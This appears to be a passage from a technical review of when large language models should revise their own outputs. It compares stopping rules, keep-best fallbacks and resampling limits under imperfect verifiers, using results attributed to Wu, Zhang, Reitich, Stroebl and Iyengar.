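The paper's headline result is in the second row, where the rule scored 60.6 percentage points higher than five forced rounds. It did this mostly by leaving the drafts alone, averaging 0.72 rounds per problem. It scored only 2.2 points higher than no revision, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 4.8. In the favourable setting, it scored 3 points lower than revising five times.

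Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, argues that a rule for choosing when to revise should beat both never revising and always revising. The stopping rule does poorly by that standard, because the better of those two policies (the first two columns) matches or beats it in six of the seven settings.

Calibrating the rule takes up to 300 labelled pairs, each containing an artefact before and after revision. Someone with that sample could instead measure whether revision helps, and then always revise or never revise. With gaps as large as these, even a small sample would usually be enough to choose correctly. The rule is more useful when revision helps some artefacts and harms others, and the verifier can tell which are which.

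In the stress setting with Qwen 3B, the rule did slightly better with its estimated rates than with the true ones, at 72.2% against 69.4%. The estimated false acceptance rate was about 0.19 too low, so the rule gave acceptances too much weight. This error probably helped because it led to fewer harmful revisions. With the true rates, a first draft needs five votes out of eight to avoid revision (calculated). This is a simple majority, and stopping at the first majority scored 69.0%.

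Most of these experiments used mathematics problems. For code, Wu and colleagues tested 150 MBPP problems, with a model as the verifier and unit tests as the final grader. Using estimated rates, the stopping rule ended with 53.3% correct programs in the favourable setting and 49.3% in the stress setting, the same as with the true rates. The paper gives no MBPP scores for never revising or for revising a fixed number of times, so the results show that estimation errors did not lower the scores on these problems, but not that the rule improved them.

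### The rates change from round to round

If the rates had stayed constant, five forced rounds would have left about 29% of the answers correct in the stress setting and about 94% in the favourable setting (calculated). The measured results were lower, at 11.6% and 87.5%, probably because later revisions repaired less. In the favourable setting, the repair rate fell from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth.

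If the damage rate stays the same, a boundary calculated from first-round rates is therefore too high for later rounds. For example, if the damage rate in the favourable setting stayed at 0.02, the boundary would drop from 0.954 to about 0.62 (calculated) by the fifth round. A loop still using 0.954 would keep revising artefacts that it should leave alone.

Wu and colleagues also tested a case in which revision suddenly became harmful. They cut the first drafts short, so early revisions mostly completed unfinished answers, and introduced the altered problem statements only in the third round. The share of correct answers rose from 45% to 87% after two rounds, then fell to 12% by the sixth. The stopping rule could not predict this reversal, so it ended at 69.3%, and at only 72.0% even with the true first-round rates.

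Large errors in the rule's estimates do little harm as long as they don't change the sign of the expected gain. Its estimate of Mistral's false acceptance rate was wrong by 0.66, yet the final score was within 0.3 points of the score with the true rates, because revision was so harmful for Mistral that the decision hardly depended on the estimate. In simulations, the rule chose the wrong action 18.3% of the time when the verifier was weak and the artefact was close to the boundary, and 1.4% of the time when the verifier was strong or the decision was clear.

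### A fallback for weak verifiers

The rule failed badly with Llama 3 8B as the verifier. The model accepted 35.8% of wrong answers and 39.1% of right ones, so its votes carried almost no information. The calibration method estimates error rates from the pattern of votes, without labels, which is nearly impossible when right and wrong answers get similar votes. The verifier rejected 60.9% of right answers, but the method estimated 27% from 120 samples and 7.7% from 300, so more data made the estimate worse. The rule therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of a fault and sent correct answers to be revised.

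For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose keep-best with a safety margin, in which the loop keeps its current version unless a new one gets at least five more votes out of eight. A draft with four or more votes can never be replaced, because a rival would need at least nine. In the Llama setting, this method gave 79.3%, compared with 22.3% for the stopping rule and 80.3% for no revision.

The fallback avoided a collapse in all seven settings but did better than no revision in only two. It is mainly a safeguard, and in the favourable setting it scored 6.5 points lower than five rounds of revision. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by trying every value from zero to eight on the same seven settings, so it may work less well elsewhere.

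Revision can do harm even with a strong verifier. With a specialised mathematics verifier that made few mistakes, five forced rounds cut the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%. Even when the stopping rule used the true rates, the share ended at 66.3%, below that of the first drafts.

### How much damage ordinary revision does

Zhang's experiments give a better idea of the damage revision does when the problems haven't been altered. Twenty-nine open-weight models answered questions on reading comprehension, school mathematics and cause and effect, then reconsidered their answers without any new information. Accuracy fell in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, so harmful revision isn't just a product of Wu and colleagues' stress setting. The damage rates were far lower than in that setting, though, ranging from 1.4% to 19.1% in the six cases for which Zhang gives full counts.

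Even a small damage rate can be too high when most first answers are right. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision lowers accuracy if more than about 87% of first answers are right. The model got 89% right at first (both figures calculated from the counts), and revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

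Zhang also trained *gates*, small programs that use signs such as the model's confidence in its first answer to decide whether to ask for a revision. With Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gate left it at 56.1%. A gate that predicts errors well can still fail, because the model may not be able to repair an answer that is probably wrong. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory, and none of the tasks involved writing code.

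Reitich's experiment on MBPP measured how often revision breaks working programs. Llama 3.2, a 2024 model, revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included material from a Mistral model that was meant to help, it broke 100 (28.0%). The programs, instructions and reviser were the same, so the extra material alone more than tripled the damage rate. Reitich didn't measure how many faulty programs the material would have helped to repair.

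A team can't safely use rates from another project either. Reitich estimated repair and damage rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity. The combined rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points on a new sample with the same mix of levels. When all the problems came from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, and separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. A loop calibrated on small bug fixes could likewise easily misjudge large changes.

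### Starting again has a ceiling too

Resampling can't damage a correct artefact, and a false rejection costs only another attempt, but false acceptances remain a problem.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how an imperfect verifier limits the gains from repeated attempts, using GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and other models of that time. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the expanded tests by Liu and colleagues to check which programs were correct. With unlimited attempts, a model eventually passes the original tests on almost any task, so its final accuracy depends on the share of its passing programs that are correct. That share was lower for weaker models, and some could never match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt, however many programs they wrote.

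Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each faulty program that passed, and counted no answer as 0. Although extra attempts carried no penalty, the best limit with a penalty of 4 for faulty programs was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the test. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. The penalty might well be that high for security-sensitive code, where one accepted bug can let an attacker in.

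Even when attempts are free, another one can do harm, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, and on hard tasks an accepted program is more likely to be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of task. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks were easy, and each attempt at one had an 87% chance of producing a correct program. The rest were hard, with a 13% chance per attempt. The tests accepted every correct program and 25% of the faulty ones. The table shows values calculated from their formulas and these figures, assuming that the tests have rejected all earlier attempts.

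| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Accepted and correct | Accepted but faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

The third attempt is more likely to end in a false acceptance than in a correct program. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the loop should stop after two attempts. If a faulty program does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. Hammar and colleagues' rule does not use this information, since it gives the same forecast after the ninth failure as after the first.

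The original tests in this experiment were written by people and seldom rejected correct programs. Tests written by a model may miss more incorrect programs and reject more correct ones. The effect varied a lot between models, and the best limit was much higher for some of them when the penalty was small.

Iyengar's paper from October 2026 builds on this work with an exact formula. For one task, let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is correct and $s=p(1-r)+(1-p)f$ the chance that the verifier accepts it. If the loop makes $N$ attempts and picks one of the accepted ones at random, its chance of returning a correct answer is

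$$\frac{p(1-r)}{s}\Bigl(1-(1-s)^N\Bigr)$$

The fraction at the front of the formula is an upper limit, however many attempts are made. With the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, it is about 96% on easy tasks and 37% on hard ones (calculated). The formula never falls as $N$ grows because Iyengar counts a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. Stroebl and colleagues treat a wrong answer as worse than none, so in their analysis more attempts can do harm.

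Adding judges can lower the ceiling on a loop's accuracy. Iyengar shows that this happens with a majority vote if the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Suppose a single judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a panel accepts 90% and 36% (invented figures). Correct acceptances grow by an eighth and false ones by a fifth, so an accepted answer is less likely to be right. Real judges showed this effect on competition mathematics but not on a set of difficult science questions.

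Iyengar also used the formula to divide a budget between attempts, models and verification, after measuring the rates on a small labelled sample. Across several benchmarks, including code and software repair, the chosen plan came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best one in hindsight. Every fixed rule it was compared with lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. The method only has to rank the options correctly, so an error that affects them all equally doesn't change the choice. However, it assumes that attempts at each task are independent, and a revision depends on the version before it.
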